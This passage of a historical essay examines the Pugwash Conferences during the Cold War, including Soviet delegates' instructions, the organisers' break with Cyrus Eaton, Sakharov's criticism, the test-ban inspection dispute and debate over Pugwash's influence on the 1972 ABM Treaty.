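At some point in Pugwash's early years, the Soviet government planned a World Congress on Disarmament in Moscow and invited Pugwash to send delegates. Topchiev presented the invitation to the Continuing Committee and argued that the two bodies had the same aim. Several members were inclined to accept. Rotblat thought the congress was obviously a propaganda exercise and that taking part would discredit Pugwash in the West, and he eventually persuaded the others to have nothing to do with it. Rotblat recalled that after the meeting Topchiev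 took him aside and thanked him warmly for opposing the proposal.

If Rotblat remembered this correctly, it is the nearest thing on record to a Soviet participant siding with his colleagues against his instructions. But Rotblat told the story more than 35 years after Topchiev's death, and it supports Rotblat's own view of the Soviet scientists. Topchiev also did present the invitation, as instructed. He may have thought that siding with his colleagues served the party better than its instructions did, because Pugwash was useful to Moscow only as long as Americans took it seriously. Even so, in Rotblat's account Topchiev was not sorry to lose the vote, which suggests that he was not merely transmitting orders.

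### Keeping the press out

The Continuing Committee met in December 1957, in Rotblat's office at a London medical college, and decided what kind of meetings to hold. It considered three kinds: large conferences that would address the world, smaller ones where scientists would work out the social effects of their research, and very small ones that would discuss immediate political problems and aim at governments. Russell wanted the large conferences. Leo Szilard, a guest, argued vehemently for the very small ones. The committee took a vote, which Rotblat said was the only one in its history, and Szilard's choice won by a small majority.

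At Baden in 1959, journalists pestered the participants for interviews, and the organisers came up with the formula "Private but not secret!" They sent the proceedings to everyone who had attended a conference and to heads of government, but not to the press. Rotblat reasoned, sensibly, that new ideas often sound half-baked at first and that people will not try them out in front of reporters.

The movement's privacy also drew complaints. In June 1960 Rotblat told the committee that people outside it were complaining that hardly anyone knew about it. A year earlier, Rabinowitch had written to him that Pugwash could ignore people who doubted its respectability if it wanted to rouse the world's scientists, but that it needed the trust of the "establishments" if it wanted to carry messages between governments. The organisers increasingly chose to carry messages, which left the work of rousing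 scientists to people with fewer inhibitions.

They also restricted who could speak for Pugwash. The small meetings did not have to reach agreement or make recommendations, and only the Continuing Committee, later renamed the Council, could issue a statement in the movement's name. This prevented any single participant from committing the others to a position, but the committee could still cause trouble itself, as it did in 1964 with the press release on NATO's nuclear fleet.

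Before the Venice conference of 1965, Rotblat asked Feld whether a possible Vietnam statement would hurt Pugwash in the United States. That was a sensible question for someone responsible for keeping the conferences going, but it concerned the American reaction more than the fairness of the text. Steven Muller's advice in 1967 was unusual because it dealt with the Soviet participants. He proposed talking to them frankly and confining the polemics to the plenary session. Frank talk might have achieved little, since they did not write their own instructions. Confining the polemics was the cleverer idea, because a Soviet delegate could have delivered his speech in the plenary, reported to Moscow that he had done so, and then gone to his working group to discuss the paper under consideration.

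### The break with Cyrus Eaton

The organisers' greatest embarrassment was Cyrus Eaton, who had made the conferences possible. He first offered to pay anonymously, in a letter that some of the London group took for a hoax because British children knew Captain Pugwash as a cartoon pirate. He then paid for all of the first, second and fifth conferences. For the Kitzbühel conference, the Americans raised only $24,000 towards their travel, including $10,000 from him.

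He also supplied office staff. His assistant Betty Royon and her team worked through the night to have each day's proceedings ready by morning, and at Lac Beauport they processed nearly 1,000 pages. The organisers did without them at Baden, and Rotblat later thought that conference was less effective than the earlier ones, probably because of a "lack of proper organization".

But Eaton did not stay anonymous. He held other meetings at the same house, for college presidents and various thinkers, and called those Pugwash too. Few journalists distinguished them from the scientists' conferences. In a television interview in May 1958, he said that American agencies spied on their own citizens more extensively than Hitler's had. That September he visited Khrushchev in Moscow and went straight from there to Kitzbühel. He sent Khrushchev a prize steer and received a team of three horses in return.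 Rabinowitch had been complaining about Eaton's "drum beating" since November 1957, and other Americans on the committee resented newspaper stories that made them look like Eaton's puppets.

The crisis came in 1960. On 3 May the Soviet news agency reported that Eaton had won the Lenin Peace Prize. Two weeks later a summit in Paris collapsed over the U-2 flight, and Khrushchev insulted President Eisenhower at a press conference. The next day Khrushchev waited at Orly airport for the Eatons' delayed plane, gave Anne Eaton a bouquet and chatted with the couple for twenty minutes in front of the cameras. In July Skobeltsyn, a Soviet member of the Continuing Committee, travelled to Nova Scotia to speak at the prize ceremony before about 5,000 people. Russell wrote to Rotblat that he hoped his emotions on the occasion were "thoroughly Christian".

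The committee discussed Eaton for much of its June meeting. Its Western members wanted to be rid of him but feared what he might do in the newspapers if they offended him, and Powell advised against any formal break. Topchiev did not see the problem. He said that if a businessman exaggerated his role, somebody should stop him, but that without Eaton there would have been no conferences. He also thought Eaton had to be invited to Moscow. The committee did agree to replace Betty Royon as conference secretary, and Vladimir Pavlichenko succeeded her.

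To guard against Eaton, an American who sounded too friendly to Moscow, the committee gave the secretary's job to a man who worked for the KGB. The other members may have felt that they could hardly object, because the Soviet Academy was the host. In September Topchiev also proposed that nobody issue any publicity without consulting the committee. That rule, with some help from Soviet censorship, kept Eaton quiet in Moscow. These measures solved a problem of appearances in America, but they also gave the Soviet hosts more control over the conference.

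The three American members, Rabinowitch, Harrison Brown and Bentley Glass, publicly distanced the conferences from Eaton before the Moscow meeting. On 13 September a news agency quoted Eaton as saying that "his" scientists would meet in Moscow because the State Department would not admit Chinese physicists. A presidential campaign was under way, and several American scientists had already withdrawn from the conference for fear of attacks at home. The three members responded in a public letter that Eaton had neither started the conferences nor decided what they discussed, and that from now on he could come only as a guest. They thanked him for his generosity, but explained that "his exclusive support of their conferences may place them in the wrong light".

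The letter also said that Eaton had never tried to influence the conferences' conclusions. Rotblat, however, remembered that Eaton had insisted on changes to the public statement at the 1959 conference on chemical and biological weapons. Rotblat's memory was not perfect, since he dated the letter to 1959, a year too early. But the three Americans had an obvious reason to leave out such an incident, because it would have confirmed what their critics suspected about the earlier statements.

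They wanted to drop the name Pugwash as well and become the Conferences on Science and World Affairs, or COSWA. When the others objected, they offered to settle for "P-COSWA", with a silent P. The 1962 London conference combined the two names, but everybody kept saying Pugwash.

The break with Eaton did not satisfy the people it was meant for, and the following May Dodd's staff still listed his money among their reasons for suspicion. Kennedy's election probably did more for Pugwash's standing in Washington than the letter did. The break was also incomplete. The American group's accounts for September 1962 showed $35,805, of which $1,200 had come from Eaton. In December 1963 Rabinowitch worried that Eaton would be "disruptive" at the conference in India, but felt that someone who had given so much had a right to come, and suggested inviting him for the last few days. In January 1967 John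 Voss of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences asked whether Eaton was one of the "untouchables" for fundraising. The answer was apparently no, since the request for $10,000 followed.

Rotblat remarked in 1998 that Eaton's main demands, détente with the Soviet Union and recognition of China, had come to seem modest. Richard Nixon, a Republican president, pursued both in the early 1970s. The scientists broke with Eaton because they could not risk Americans thinking that he spoke for them, not because he was a Soviet agent or even because he was wrong.

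### The distance from Russell

Russell was also a liability, but he cooperated. When Burhop tried to nominate him for a World Peace Council prize in 1957, Russell declined because he had to be seen as impartial. In January 1958 he became president of the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, a British mass movement, and Rotblat joined its first executive committee. The two men agreed that the campaign and Pugwash might sometimes conflict, and Rotblat resigned about a month later to concentrate on Pugwash.

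Russell kept the chair of the Continuing Committee but had less and less time for it. In 1960 he helped found the Committee of 100, which broke the law in its protests against nuclear weapons. He expected the audience to hiss him when he spoke at the London conference in 1962, but everybody except the British science minister gave him a standing ovation.

Russell's campaign against the Vietnam War made matters worse. In March 1967 the American biophysicist Alexander Rich warned Feld that it was hurting Pugwash's reputation and might make it harder to get letters of recommendation from senators. Rotblat put much of the blame on Ralph Schoenman, a young American who worked for Russell without pay and had begun to act in Russell's name. Rotblat later said that a CIA agent could not have damaged Russell's credibility more. He tried to raise money for a paid secretary to replace Schoenman, failed,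 and finally went to Russell's house in Wales to complain about Schoenman in person. In December 1969, two months before his death, Russell broke with Schoenman.

Rotblat treated Russell much better than the Americans treated Eaton. He visited Russell after every conference to report on it and never disowned him in public. Their agreed 1958 division of labour made this possible, because Russell protested through other organisations, whereas Eaton campaigned under the Pugwash name that the scientists also used.

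### What other scientists thought

In 1959 Eaton's office sent a questionnaire to 35,000 scientists worldwide, including 5,000 in the Soviet Union, to find out how much support the conferences had. The response rate was 83 per cent in the Soviet Union and about 20 per cent in the West. Soviet scientists overwhelmingly wanted large open meetings to influence public opinion, while most of the Westerners who replied preferred small ones. But the Soviet Academy ran the Soviet part of the survey and probably counted the answers. A scientist whose employer sent him a questionnaire about a movement the party had praised in *Pravda* had good reason to return it with the expected answers.

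Rotblat wanted to know why so few British scientists had answered, so he sent them a second questionnaire. This time 90 per cent replied, which he thought might be because he had enclosed a stamped envelope. He reported that 48 per cent favoured Pugwash, 27 per cent opposed it and 25 per cent were indifferent.

Rotblat was pleased with this, though it meant that Pugwash lacked majority support in the country where it had its office. The reasons people gave for ignoring the first questionnaire are more informative. The most common, at 18 per cent, was that they had mislaid it. But 17.5 per cent did not want to get involved in anything political, 7.5 per cent disagreed with Pugwash's ideas, 2 per cent disapproved of the committee's views and 1.5 per cent disliked the name. Another 15 per cent said that they never answered questionnaires on principle, although they had evidently answered the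 second one.

Rabinowitch's survey of the US National Academy of Sciences probably overstated support for the meetings. Only 13 of the 66 members who replied were opposed, but the Academy had several hundred members, and those who liked the idea were more likely to reply. His analysis was mostly about what kind of meetings to hold next, and he does not seem to have asked what might reassure the 13 opponents.

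### Rotblat's defence of the Soviet scientists

Rotblat answered the critics in the 1998 lecture. He agreed that the Soviet government had tried to manipulate Pugwash, but called the attempts clumsy and said the organisers had easily seen through them. On the way to the first conference he shared a car with Topchiev and Pavlichenko, and within half an hour he knew Pavlichenko was more than an interpreter. At the first session Pavlichenko padded his translation of Topchiev's speech with party propaganda. Rabinowitch, who had grown up speaking Russian, told him bluntly that the translation did not quite match Topchiev's words, and gave the correct version himself. Pavlichenko was more careful after that.

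Rotblat added that a few other Soviet participants at later meetings had obviously come to push the party line, but that most were genuine scientists and behaved as such. He could also point out that the Soviet participants at the first conference had accepted its statement that science develops best when no outside doctrine interferes with it.

Rotblat's defence is honest, though incomplete, and the story about the translation shows that Western participants were not helpless. But the archives do not support his distinction between genuine scientists and Soviet participants who acted on instructions. The 1958 directives applied to the whole delegation, and in 1962 the physicist Artsimovich presumably had the same orders as General Talensky.

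Another problem with Rotblat's confidence that he could spot manipulation is that he noticed the attempts he did because they were clumsy. If a respected physicist had argued the Academy's line on underground tests calmly and with figures, Rotblat would have counted him among the genuine scientists. He might have been right, but he could not have told whether the physicist believed the argument. A Soviet delegate could also sign the sentence about outside doctrine without difficulty, since Soviet officials did not regard Marxism as imposed on science from outside.

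### Sakharov's letters

Andrei Sakharov, a principal designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb who later became the country's most famous dissident, disagreed with Rotblat about the Soviet participants. In his 1982 letter, quoted in *Two Letters to the Pugwash*, he called them "well-disciplined functionaries of one gigantic bureaucratic machine" and argued that this made Pugwash less useful for discussing the world's security. He linked Pugwash's weakness to the Soviet military build-up, the invasion of Afghanistan, the repression in Poland and the closed nature of Soviet society. In his letters he asked Pugwash to judge both superpowers by the same standards, defend human rights and protect persecuted scientists. The second letter, written for the anniversary meeting in Canada, never reached it and arrived in the West only months later.

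Sakharov had been a member of the Soviet Academy for almost thirty years and knew how it worked, but he had not attended the meetings he was describing. His phrase describes the directives of 1958 well, but it does not fit Topchiev's handling of Szilard, or Artsimovich with Brennan's sketch in his pocket. His demand for equal standards is harder to answer. The Nice statement of 1968 did not meet it, since it made a demand of Washington but apparently none of Moscow.

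Sakharov was living under guard in Gorky, a city closed to foreigners, when he wrote the second letter. The Soviet government had sent him there without trial in January 1980, after he criticised the invasion of Afghanistan. The US National Academy of Sciences, which had made him a foreign associate in 1973, suspended its joint seminars with the Soviet Academy, at first for six months, but let individual scientists decide whether to travel. In 1981 a new committee of the US academy began private talks on arms control with Soviet scientists.

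Pugwash did not suspend its meetings. The Soviet group kept coming, and in August 1982 Pugwash held its annual conference in Warsaw while Poland was under martial law. Rotblat's 1998 lecture does not mention Sakharov. It says that Pugwash had never had a serious crisis and that no participant had ever walked out of a meeting. Rotblat was proud of that record, with some reason, but it was easier to keep if nobody insisted on discussing the subject most likely to make the Soviet group leave.

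Sakharov was an awkward subject inside the movement too. In August 1973 forty members of the Soviet Academy denounced him in a letter to *Pravda*, including Skobeltsyn, who had sat on the first Continuing Committee. Petr Kapitsa, whom Moscow had kept at home in 1957, did not sign it, and in November 1980 he wrote to the head of the KGB on Sakharov's behalf.

A similar letter caused a scandal for another organisation. In 1985 the Nobel Peace Prize went to International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, which the American cardiologist Bernard Lown had founded with a Soviet colleague, Yevgeny Chazov. Chazov treated the Soviet leaders and sat on the party's Central Committee. It then came out that in 1973 he and other medical academicians had signed a letter condemning Sakharov. Western politicians, including the West German chancellor, Helmut Kohl, protested, but the Nobel committee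 stood by its decision.

Chazov had signed a letter in a campaign against a colleague, which was worse than keeping quiet. Yet the physicians could hardly have found a co-founder with better access to the Soviet leadership, and he had that access because he was the sort of man who signed such letters. Topchiev's party standing had posed a milder form of the same problem in 1956.

### Was it right to keep quiet?

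The argument for silence starts from Pugwash's purpose, which was to reduce the risk of a war that could kill hundreds of millions of people. Pugwash needed Soviet scientists in the room to do that. If the Council had condemned Sakharov's exile, its Soviet members would have had to oppose the text in public or leave, and those who hesitated might have lost permission to travel. Speaking privately could be kinder and more effective than passing a resolution, and Kapitsa evidently thought it worth trying. Pugwash had not helped Pauling either, so it was not singling out Soviet victims for neglect.

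Pugwash had, however, repeatedly criticised American policy in Vietnam, despite warnings from the State Department that it would lose goodwill by doing so. Its caution about Moscow was therefore a choice rather than a general rule of silence, and it shielded the Soviet government from the kind of criticism that Washington received. Silence also weakened the case for attending the conferences. If a Soviet physicist could lose his freedom for saying what he thought about Afghanistan, a Western listener could learn very little from his colleagues' agreement with official policy.

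The American academy's response suggests that there was a middle course. The academy gave up the exchanges that brought the Soviet Academy prestige but opened talks on arms control, where silence would have been dangerous. This was easier for a purely American body than for Pugwash, whose Council had Soviet members. It also did not free Sakharov, who remained in Gorky until Mikhail Gorbachev let him return to Moscow in December 1986. But the talks survived the protest, which weakens the claim that Pugwash had to choose between defending Sakharov and keeping contact with Soviet scientists.

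Pugwash faced the problem again when Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Pugwash's Russian committee is still close to the government. Since March 2022 it has also been a crime in Russia to "discredit" the armed forces, so Russian participants who signed a plain condemnation of the invasion would risk prosecution. They could more safely sign a ceasefire appeal that named no aggressor, but their Ukrainian colleagues would have good reason to refuse.

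## Did the talks influence arms control all the same?

A scientist who has orders about what to argue can still pass on what he hears to the people who gave him the orders, as Topchiev did when he forwarded Szilard's paper in 1959. It is harder to show that anything a government learned this way changed its policy. The best test cases are the partial ban on nuclear tests of 1963 and the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences.

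### The sealed boxes

Negotiators could not agree on how to police a ban on underground nuclear tests. A small underground explosion can look much like an earthquake in recordings from a distant seismometer. The American government therefore wanted inspectors to visit the sites of some unexplained tremors, but the Soviet government suspected that the inspectors would spy.

At the London Pugwash conference of September 1962, Soviet and American scientists signed a statement proposing automatic seismic stations as a partial solution. These sealed "black boxes" would record tremors on the territory of the nuclear powers without foreign staff. Better records from inside the country would leave fewer tremors unexplained and so reduce the need for on-site inspections.

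Khrushchev brought up the proposal in a letter to Kennedy on 19 December, describing it as a British idea that the United States had accepted. Kennedy replied in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963) that he had heard of it as a Soviet idea. He wrote that the Americans who signed had spoken only for themselves and that none of them was a seismologist. Arthur Dean, the chief American negotiator, had already told the Soviet side that he was highly sceptical of the Pugwash reports for the same reason.

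The two letters are better evidence of influence than anything historians have found on missile defence. Within three months, an idea from a private conference had reached both leaders, who were discussing where to put the boxes. Khrushchev offered three sites. Kennedy objected that all three lay outside the most active earthquake zones, so they would help detect tremors but not identify them as earthquakes. He wanted stations near Kamchatka and Tashkent, and observers who could bring portable seismometers to check the readings. In January 1963 Khrushchev agreed to move two of the stations.

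The boxes were never installed, because the treaty the governments signed that August did not cover underground tests. Private American scientists finally set up seismometers near a Soviet test site in 1986.

### How many inspections?

The two governments were further apart on visits by inspectors. Dean (1963) recounts in *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25* how he explained the American figures to Vasily Kuznetsov, a Soviet deputy foreign minister, in New York in November 1962. The United States had asked for one visit for every five unidentified tremors. Soviet scientists had claimed there were no more than 60 such tremors a year in their country, which would mean twelve visits, while the Americans thought there might be as many as 100, which would mean twenty. Better instruments had since allowed Washington to ask for fewer visits.

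| Date | Soviet offer (visits a year) | American demand (visits a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Before November 1961 | Two or three | Twelve to twenty |
| November 1961 | None | Twelve to twenty |
| December 1962 | Two or three | Eight to ten |
| April 1963 | Three | Seven |
| July 1963 | None | The treaty left out underground tests |

Khrushchev seems to have thought that his December 1962 offer would settle the matter. According to Kennedy's reply, Khrushchev believed Dean had told Kuznetsov that the United States might accept two to four inspections. Kennedy wrote that Dean had mentioned only eight to ten.

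Dean insisted that no misunderstanding was possible. But by his own account, when Kuznetsov reminded him that he had earlier spoken of a "small" number of inspections, Dean did not deny it. He then said the right figure was nearer to eight or ten than to two or three, which a listener hoping for a bargain could have taken to mean six. Dean was also writing for the official record of the Geneva talks, after Kuznetsov had publicly claimed that Dean had accepted three inspections, so he had a strong motive to remember being clear.

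Dean was a diplomat, so the confusion did not come only from unofficial talks. The other likely source was Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, who had attended the 1960 Moscow conference. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Between Secretary of State Rusk and the Editor* records an account from Norman Cousins, an American magazine editor who carried messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev. Cousins said that a well-connected Russian named Zhukov claimed Wiesner had told him two or three inspections would be enough. Zhukov also claimed that Khrushchev was convinced three inspections and three automatic stations would fully satisfy Washington.

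This is third-hand, but Wiesner may well have said something like it. In a television interview (American Archive of Public Broadcasting, *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Jerome Wiesner, 1986*), he said that most of his colleagues had never expected to carry out even one inspection and that the exact number "really didn't matter". He thought the inspections were mainly meant to stop American opponents of the treaty from claiming that the Russians were testing in secret, and that five would have been a good compromise.

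Wiesner knew that an engineer's opinion about how many inspections would be technically sufficient is very different from a government's statement about how many it will accept, but a Soviet listener might not have. A Soviet official in Wiesner's position would hardly have mentioned a number without permission, so someone used to that system could easily have taken a personal remark for an authorised hint. Critics of Pugwash worried that Americans would mistake instructed Soviet delegates for free individuals, but in this case the Soviet side probably mistook an American's personal opinion for a message from his government.

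Soviet listeners may also have overestimated how much Wiesner knew. The University of Virginia Press's *Meeting on the Soviet Union on 29 September 1962* describes how Kennedy asked him to suggest answers to some Soviet complaints about the test ban talks. Kennedy did not tell him that the complaints came from a letter Khrushchev had just written.

### What the misunderstanding cost

Khrushchev had offered inspections he did not want, and Washington told him they were too few. Wiesner recalled that Khrushchev later told an American reporter he had not dared to go back to the Politburo for more, because its members would have said that Kennedy was playing him for a fool.

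The two governments kept trying for some months. In April 1963 Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, suggested a quota of inspections over several years instead of one. According to a note to the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963), American and Soviet scientists had also discussed the idea in recent talks. The telegram told the ambassador to say, if asked, that the United States had never meant to suggest it would accept only two to four inspections.

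The State Department's *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16* reports that Khrushchev announced he would no longer accept any inspections, even the two or three he had agreed to before. He was still willing to accept the black boxes, but the governments settled for the partial ban, and both countries went on testing underground for decades.

The evidence does not show that a loose remark cost the world a complete test ban. The governments had not agreed on how an inspection would work, and Kennedy thought they could hardly settle the number before they did. Senators had warned him that they might not approve the treaty. Wiesner gave the weapons developers much of the blame. They could accept a partial ban because it let them keep testing underground, and he suspected that Soviet developers felt the same way. The misunderstanding embarrassed Khrushchev and probably made him less willing to compromise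 again, when the two sides were only four inspections a year apart.

Wiesner's private contacts had served Kennedy better in 1961. Early in his presidency, Kennedy suggested that Wiesner go and find out what the Russians he knew thought about a test ban. Wiesner came back convinced that they would not agree to anything for the time being. He was right, and the Soviet Union resumed testing that September. Informal conversations are safer for judging a mood, as Wiesner did on that trip, than for passing on a number.

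### Why a defence could be dangerous

American scientists first seriously pressed the case against missile defence on their Soviet colleagues at the Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India, in January 1964. The argument is counterintuitive, because shooting down an incoming nuclear missile seems obviously good.

Suppose two countries each have 200 missiles and rely on them to deter an attack. One then builds a defence that might stop half of the other's missiles. The other can restore its threat by building 200 more, which may well be cheaper than the defence. Since it cannot know how well the defence works, it will probably build more than 200 to be safe. The country with the defence now faces more missiles than before, and it may respond by expanding both its defence and its own missile force.

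Defences could also make a crisis more dangerous. A defence that would fail against a full attack might stop the few missiles an enemy had left after being hit. If both countries had defences, each would have a reason to strike first. Opponents of missile defence therefore wanted both countries to stay vulnerable, so that neither could gain by attacking.

At Udaipur, Jack Ruina, an American engineer who had worked on defence research for the Pentagon, proposed a ban on missile defences, but the Soviet delegation rejected it. Mikhail Millionshchikov, who took over the Soviet Pugwash group that year, later recalled that they had not even thought it necessary to analyse the idea. They assumed that no one could ban defences without also dealing with offensive missiles. After what their country had suffered in the Second World War, he said, they could not have put such a proposal to the Soviet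 public "let alone to ourselves".

### Three days in Moscow

The Soviet-American Disarmament Study Group (SADS) gave the Americans a better place to pursue the subject than a large conference. Szilard had first suggested these small bilateral talks in 1958. Paul Doty chaired the American side, which worked under the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, and Millionshchikov came to chair the Soviet side.

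In the early 1960s, according to Evangelista, the State Department barred advisers to the American arms control agency from pursuing such bilateral contacts under Pugwash's name. When the group met in Moscow from 28 to 30 December 1967, Doty regretted that its members had been unable to keep in close touch for three years.

The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *U.S.-Soviet Discussions* is an unusually detailed American record of this meeting and the best available evidence of how the argument over missile defence went. Both countries were building defences by then. The Soviet Union was installing one around Moscow, and the United States had announced a "thin" system, which it said would stop a small Chinese attack but not a Soviet one.

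Doty, Ruina and Wiesner explained how each side was reacting to the other. George Rathjens, a former government scientist, said that the United States was reacting to the Soviet defences, perhaps too strongly, by putting several warheads on each of its new missiles.

The Soviet participants neither simply gave in nor all read out a prepared line. Anatoly Blagonravov, an aerospace engineer, doubted that defences drove improvements in missiles, since engineers would improve them anyway, but he conceded that defences could affect how many missiles a country built. Aleksandr Shchukin, a radio engineer, spotted a flaw in the American idea of allowing thin defences, saying that a defence too thin to upset the balance was a "cobweb" that would not stop anything. Lev Artsimovich, who had pocketed Brennan's sketch in 1962, said that his side did not distinguish between thin and thick defences and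 that whoever had introduced the distinction should have thought about it.

Millionshchikov's position is hard to establish. *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, Rani's case study testing the claims in Evangelista's book *Unarmed Forces* (1999), finds strong evidence that he changed his mind in 1964. He was deeply sceptical in January but more sympathetic later that year, after further informal meetings. The evidence is mainly the recollections of two Americans who met him before and after.

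The record of 1967 only partly supports this. Millionshchikov himself put ways of reducing missile defences and "keeping them thin" on the agenda, and when Wiesner asked whether he really meant it, he said yes. In 1964 he had not thought the subject worth analysing. But he said the Americans were the ones who had changed, because they were now willing to limit offensive missiles at the same time, and that he was very satisfied with this. He would not yet take the matter to his leaders, explaining that they would examine him like a student and that he did not want to face questions he could not answer.

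He was right that the Americans had changed their position. At Udaipur they had wanted to discuss only defences, and Wiesner admitted in Moscow that they had only begun to assess the problem at the time. The Soviet scientists had always insisted on treating offence and defence together, and the 1972 agreements covered both. The usual account, in which Americans taught strategy to Russians, therefore leaves out Soviet influence on the Americans. The American shift was also partly due to the US government, which was already willing to discuss both kinds of weapon.

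The meeting ended with a list of about a dozen questions to study and no agreement on any of them. The geochemist Aleksandr Vinogradov complained that no Pugwash proposal had become policy and blamed technical obstacles.

The Americans had come with a more modest aim. Three weeks earlier, they had discussed the trip with officials from the State Department and the arms control agency. The National Security Archive's *Notes from Washington Meeting* (1967) record that almost everyone in the American group thought the most useful result would be to bring the Soviet government to official talks. The US government had proposed such talks and was waiting for the Soviet government to name a date. The Soviet government agreed to the talks in mid-1968, but the invasion of Czechoslovakia delayed them until November 1969.

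### From the scientists to the leaders

The official negotiations, known as SALT, produced the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in May 1972. It allowed each country two defended sites, one around its capital and one around a missile field, and in 1974 the two governments reduced this to one site each. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

Evangelista argues that Soviet scientists took the American argument to their leaders and helped to persuade them. Much of his case concerns their opportunity to do so. As Rani summarises it, the scientists had personal and institutional ties to party leader Leonid Brezhnev, prime minister Aleksei Kosygin and the commission that decided on arms control. In his closing essay for Kraft and Sachse's collection, Evangelista adds that Kosygin's daughter, Liudmila Gvishiani, attended several Pugwash meetings in the late 1960s and early 1970s.

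He also has some evidence that officials were paying attention. At a conference in 1967, a leading Soviet scientist argued for limits on missile defence while a Soviet military man argued against them, and the leaders noticed the disagreement. The Soviet government later began to defend limits in the terms the American scientists had used. Rani points out that this could have been tactful rather than sincere, since using American arguments was a good way to show Americans that Moscow wanted a deal.

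Other writers have reached similar conclusions. The German political scientist Kubbig (1998) drew on sources that no one had systematically evaluated before and described the Pugwash scientists as "icebreakers" during the Cold War and the Vietnam War. Physics Today's *Arms Control Physics* credits the change in Soviet opinion with contributing to the treaty. But Kubbig's image fits the claim that the scientists opened a channel better than the larger claim that they changed policy through it.

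To prove that the talks influenced Soviet policy on missile defence, a historian would want a memorandum from before the Soviet decision in which Millionshchikov or a colleague explained the American argument to Brezhnev or Kosygin and recommended limits. Minutes in which one of the leaders repeated the argument would be even better evidence. Nobody has published either. Evangelista's most valuable find, Millionshchikov's report of September 1972, shows how the Soviet group judged its own effect on the negotiations. But it dates from four months after the treaty, and Millionshchikov was appealing for continued support, so he had good reason to claim some of the credit.

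The archives contain firmer evidence that an American scientist influenced a smaller Soviet decision, whether to keep talking. In the early years, the Soviet Foreign Ministry preferred openly pro-Communist organisations to Pugwash. Evangelista found that Khrushchev overruled the ministry after meeting and corresponding with Szilard, who had convinced him that Pugwash and the bilateral talks were worth having.

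Missing documents do not prove that the conversations never took place. Soviet leaders kept much of their decision-making secret, and a physicist could speak to a minister without leaving a record. In *Pugwash literature review*, Rubinson (2019) lists the private nature of the conferences and the organisation's complicated structure among the obstacles to research. But historians are also partly responsible for the gap. Evangelista complains that many of the essays in Kraft and Sachse's collection are "curiously devoid" of discussion of whether Pugwash affected questions of war and peace, even though that was its purpose.

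### Other reasons for the treaty

The Soviet leaders may have agreed to limit missile defences just because theirs did not work. In May 1966 Spurgeon Keeny, of the National Security Council staff, advised the White House that a very small number of missiles with decoys could probably overwhelm the defences around Moscow. By 1967 the United States had more than a thousand missiles, but Unredacted's *Declassified SAC History Indicates Massive Nuclear Strikes Planned Against Soviet Anti-Missile Sites* (2017) reports that the system's designers had planned for only six or seven incoming missiles.

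If the Soviet leaders knew this, they gave up very little in 1972 and did not need a theory of stability to stop spending money on something useless. The cost argument is not quite so simple, though, because at the Moscow meeting Doty listed better defences and changes in the relative cost of offence and defence among his new worries. Even the American opponents still considered the question open in 1967.

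The leaders also had political reasons. Brezhnev and Kosygin wanted an arms control agreement of some kind to improve relations with the United States. According to the National Security Archive's *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972*, President Nixon's officials valued the treaty because it could check the growth of the Soviet nuclear threat. They had a defence programme to trade away and wanted limits on Soviet missiles in return.

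American officials could also have made the argument against missile defence without Pugwash. In June 1967 Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, made it directly to Kosygin, who rejected it. The scientists' best claim to influence is that they could repeat the argument over several years to people who had come to trust them, whereas a Soviet leader would suspect a trick if an American defence secretary told him to stop defending his cities.

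Rani considers two explanations about equally likely. One is that Soviet experts had already lost faith in the technology, and the leaders would have accepted limits anyway. The other, which Evangelista favours, is that enough optimism remained in Moscow that the leaders would not have accepted limits without the scientists' warnings. Rani nevertheless calls the treaty a "big win" for Track II dialogue. One reader fairly objected that this is hard to reconcile with even odds that the scientists were unnecessary. Another, who was writing a doctoral thesis on arms control, noted that the deal also depended on official negotiations and on the private channel between Henry Kissinger and the Soviet ambassador. Rani replied that Pugwash had probably been necessary for the Soviet side to propose extensive limits, but not for the treaty as a whole.

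The evidence supports a weaker conclusion than Evangelista's. The scientists very probably made the American argument familiar in Moscow before the official talks began. Whether that changed the outcome depends on what Brezhnev and Kosygin believed about their own missiles, which the known documents do not settle.

The treaty may also have mattered less than its admirers thought. The Soviet arsenal kept growing quickly after 1972, and Rani doubts that it would have grown much faster without the treaty. The treaty's main benefit was probably to show that the two governments could agree at all.

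### Was it the right goal?

Mark Kramer, the editor of the *Journal of Cold War Studies*, objected to the very goal of a world without nuclear weapons. *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War* (Kraft, Nehring and Sachse, 2018) introduced his journal's special issue on Pugwash. Kramer spent a third of his editor's note attacking the goal, and called Pugwash and other groups that pursued it "deeply misguided". On this view, achieving the goal would have been worse than failing to, because nuclear weapons helped to prevent a war between the superpowers.

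Evangelista gave Kramer credit for publishing the research but found the attack odd. He did not argue the point at length, but a remark elsewhere in his review supports a stronger reply. He says American participants had to work hard to persuade their Soviet colleagues to accept deterrence. They wanted to limit missile defences so that each country could still destroy the other. Someone who shares Kramer's faith in deterrence should therefore approve of what they did, whatever the founders had hoped for in 1955. Japanese Pugwash scientists, who wanted to abolish nuclear weapons, criticised the Americans and Russians for supporting deterrence.

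### The most loyal had the best access

The minutes of the Moscow meeting identify Shchukin, who made the remark about the cobweb, as an academician at an electrical engineering institute in Leningrad. He was also a lieutenant general and deputy chief of the Military-Industrial Commission, which supervised Soviet weapons production. The National Security Archive's *Participants in the December 1967 SADS conference in Moscow*, compiled decades later, lists his posts.

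Several other people sat at the back of the room and said nothing. According to the National Security Archive, they included a colonel general from the General Staff who handled disarmament, another deputy chairman of the Military-Industrial Commission, a member of the Foreign Ministry and a KGB colonel. The Archive also lists a first deputy defence minister named Sokolov, but the surname is very common in Russia, so this identification could be mistaken.

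This list is strong evidence that the talks were not a free exchange between independent scientists, but it also shows that the Americans had an excellent audience if they wanted the Soviet government to hear their case against missile defence. Men from the ministries and the arms industry heard the argument themselves, so the Americans did not have to rely on Millionshchikov to pass it on. The supervision that made Soviet speakers careful also made American arguments more likely to reach the relevant officials.

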